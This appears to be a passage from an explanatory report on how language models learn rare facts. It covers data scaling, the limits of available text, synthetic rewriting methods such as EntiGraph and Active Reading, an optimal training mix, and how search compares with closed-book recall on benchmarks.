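Progress in proprietary models is harder to explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% on SimpleQA Verified and Gemini 3 Pro 72.1%, according to Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's own test put the later Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.6%. The gain from 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro closed 39% of the gap to a perfect score. That is close to the 36% forecast for ten times the data, but the match means little because SimpleQA Verified does not weight facts by frequency. On DeepSeek's size trend, the same gain would require a model 3.4 times larger. Reasoning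 or reinforcement learning could also account for much of it, and Google has not published the figures needed to separate these explanations.

Other comparisons have similar problems. Claude Fable 5.2's 79% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* may not be comparable with Claude Fable 5.1's 67% on an earlier edition, because the questions may differ. Epoch AI's instruction not to abstain cut the share of declined questions on SimpleQA Verified from an average of 15% to under 1%, so scores from before and after it are not comparable either. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had trained on the test's questions, which would let it recall the answers however rare the facts are elsewhere.

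### How much text is left

A tenfold increase is also close to the most that developers can expect from existing text. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 300 trillion tokens of high-quality training data, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. That is about nine times as many tokens as V4-Pro trained on. At s = 1.24, a model that trained on all of them, and had the capacity to store what it learned, would know about 5.9 times as many facts as V4-Pro and have a 35% smaller frequency-weighted gap.

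Even training on all available text would leave a frequency cutoff below which a model can't learn a fact in a single pass. A model that needs 100 exposures, for example, won't learn a fact that appears only 20 times. More text is written every year, but most of it probably repeats well-known facts, and few people will write again about an obscure composer's schooling.

Developers can add to the stock by looking for text in new places. DeepSeek built a larger multilingual collection for V4 to capture rare knowledge from different cultures. For V4.1-Flash, its developers found that their web crawler favoured pages that were mostly text. They went back to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to find more pages with images, and also used PDF files. This multimodal data made up one in eight tokens of the final collection.

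A model can learn more rare facts from specialised collections than the forecast suggests. For example, adding a botanical archive to a web corpus barely changes the corpus size D but can raise the frequency of the archive's facts a thousandfold.

### Rewriting rare documents

Developers can also raise the frequency of a fact by generating more text about it. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method for teaching a model the contents of a small set of documents. A program extracts the entities that the documents mention, such as people, places and ideas, and links them in a graph. A language model then writes new passages from the graph, and the target model continues its pretraining on them. These passages repeat the same facts in many different contexts.

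In the main experiments, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also describes, GPT-4 turned 1.3 million tokens of documents into 455 million tokens of new text, 350 times as many. Continued pretraining on the new text improved a model's accuracy on questions about the documents by 80% as much as giving it the documents when it answered.

At that ratio, developers could not rewrite all their training data, since rewriting V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would produce more than 11 quadrillion. But they could rewrite a billion tokens of documents about rare facts into 350 billion, about 1% of a 33-trillion-token training run.

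In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model devise its own learning strategies for each document and apply them to produce training text. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on this text answered 66% of the questions in a Wikipedia-based part of SimpleQA. This was a 313% relative improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on the documents, which implies a score of about 16% for fine-tuning. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the score was 26%, and the reported improvement implies 10% for fine-tuning.

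Lin and colleagues then generated a trillion tokens in this way to train WikiExpert, an 8-billion-parameter model specialised in Wikipedia. It beat models with hundreds of billions of parameters at answering factual questions. The version of English Wikipedia that Gottesman and colleagues annotated has about 3.6 billion tokens. If that version was the source, Lin and colleagues generated about 280 tokens for each original one, a ratio similar to EntiGraph's.

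WikiExpert is strong evidence that size doesn't always limit small models' recall of rare facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of this size could store about five times as many facts as Wikipedia contains. Ordinary pretraining doesn't teach it Wikipedia's facts because most of them appear too rarely in the training data.

The tests measured recall of facts from documents the researchers had chosen to teach. This is a fair test of the method, but the 66% score is not comparable with that of a model trained on the web at large. A developer would also want to know what the model forgot, since O'Neill and colleagues and Marek and colleagues both found that new training can overwrite old knowledge. Any mistake in the rewriting also exposes the model to a false statement hundreds of times.

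DeepSeek's removal of model-generated text is compatible with these results because it targets weak models' output and poor translations, which add exposures to facts that are already common enough. DeepSeek is also exploring ways to use models to improve training data, as a basis for large-scale synthetic data.

### The best mix of training text

Rewriting lets developers choose how often each fact appears, which raises the question of what frequencies they should choose. Novikov solves this for a learner that masters a fact at its first exposure. Let q_k be the share of questions about fact k when people use the model, and p_k the share of the D training examples that state it. A small increase in p_k improves recall in proportion to

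q_k · (1 − p_k)^(D−1)

This is large for facts that users often ask about and that the rest of the training text is likely to miss. In the best mix, the value is the same for every fact included, because otherwise moving examples from one fact to another would help. Solving for the shares gives

p_k = 1 − (m − 1) · q_k^(−a) / Σ q_j^(−a), with a = 1/(D − 1)

where m is the number of facts included and the sum runs over those facts. If the formula gives a negative share for a fact, the best choice is to leave the fact out. In practice, one sorts the facts by q_k and includes as many as possible while every share stays positive.

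In Novikov's example of four situations, the best shares with five training examples are 42.7%, 34.8%, 22.5% and zero, from the most common situation to the rarest. This mix gives an expected recall of 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for copying the frequencies in use and 76.3% for an equal mix. Novikov notes that omitting the rarest situation contradicts the common practice of including a few examples of everything. As the number of examples grows, the best mix approaches equal shares for all facts, however often people ask about each one.

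For a long list of facts and a large D, the formula simplifies, and the best number of exposures for a fact is roughly the natural logarithm of how many times more often people ask about it than about the rarest fact included. A fact that people ask about a thousand times as often as the rarest should get about seven exposures. In natural text, it would get a thousand times as many exposures as the rarest.

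Natural text repeats common facts far more often than a model needs, even though models need more than one exposure to learn a fact. Suppose a model needs 100 exposures per fact, its training text contains a billion fact mentions, and both the text and users' questions follow Zipf's law with s = 1.24. With natural text, the model learns about 125,000 facts and misses 5.2% of questions. If developers instead gave it exactly 100 exposures to each of the 10 million most common facts, it would learn 80 times as many and miss 1.8%. Each further tenfold increase in data would then multiply the number of facts learned by 10 and cut missed questions by 42%, compared with a factor of 6.4 and a 36% cut for natural text.

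Real models would fall short of this, even if they had enough room. Novikov's model ignores the ways that learning one fact can interfere with or help learning another. If the learner can forget, rare facts need regular repetition, and leaving some out is no longer the best choice. Developers also don't know exactly what people will ask, and they need natural text to teach grammar and reasoning. Warm-up schedules and reweighting by learning time also change the mix, but they vary it during training, whereas Novikov looks for a single best mix.

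### Search as a substitute

A search engine needs only one page that states a fact, whereas a model may need to see the fact dozens of times to learn it. Search therefore has its greatest advantage over a model on facts that few pages mention, provided it can find one of those pages.

The FACTS benchmark tests closed-book recall and the use of search separately, with what are probably different questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores:

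| Model | Closed-book questions | Search questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The models are 46 points apart on closed-book questions and only 11 points apart on search questions. Some of the closed-book gap is probably because Claude models of that period declined to answer far more questions than Gemini models did.

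Search also lowers the value of storing more facts. Suppose a model answers from memory when it knows a fact and otherwise searches, and its searches succeed 77.7% of the time, as GPT-5's did. With 55.8% closed-book recall, it would answer 90.1% of questions correctly. Raising recall to Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% would increase this to 94.7%, so 20.6 more points of recall would add only 4.6 points of accuracy.

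This calculation overstates the benefit of search because it assumes that a model knows when it lacks a fact and that search works equally well for every fact. But models often give confident wrong answers about people they have never read about, and the facts a model doesn't know tend to be those with the fewest pages. A model can also misread the right page, as the small models that Gu, Jedidi and Lin tested often did.

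Larger models also seem to be better at searching. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, V4-Pro scored 80.4% and V4-Flash 53.5% at high reasoning effort. At maximum effort, they scored 83.4% and 73.2%, so the smaller model made up much of the difference by reasoning for longer. Stored knowledge may help a model think of what to search for and recognise a plausible answer, but larger models also reason better, and these scores don't show how much each contributes.
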